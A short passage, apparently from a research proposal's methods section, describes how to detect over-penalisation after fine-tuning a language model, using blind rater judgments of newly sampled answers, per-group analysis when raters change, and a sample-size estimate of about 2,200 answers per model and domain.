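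Log-probabilities alone would not establish whether over-penalisation had occurred, so the researchers would also sample new answers from each copy of the model and ask the same raters whether they accept them, without revealing which model wrote each answer. The sign of over-penalisation would be a fall in both the probability of the accepted answers and the share of new answers that raters accept. If the raters changed between training and test, the researchers would calculate both quantities separately for each group, since one group may accept a replacement answer that the other rejects.

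Sampling would require the most resources. The earlier estimate of about 1,100 answers from each version was for detecting a 5-point fall in one domain. Detecting a fall that is 5 points larger in the target domain than in the source domain takes about twice as many, or 2,200 answers for each combination of model and domain.
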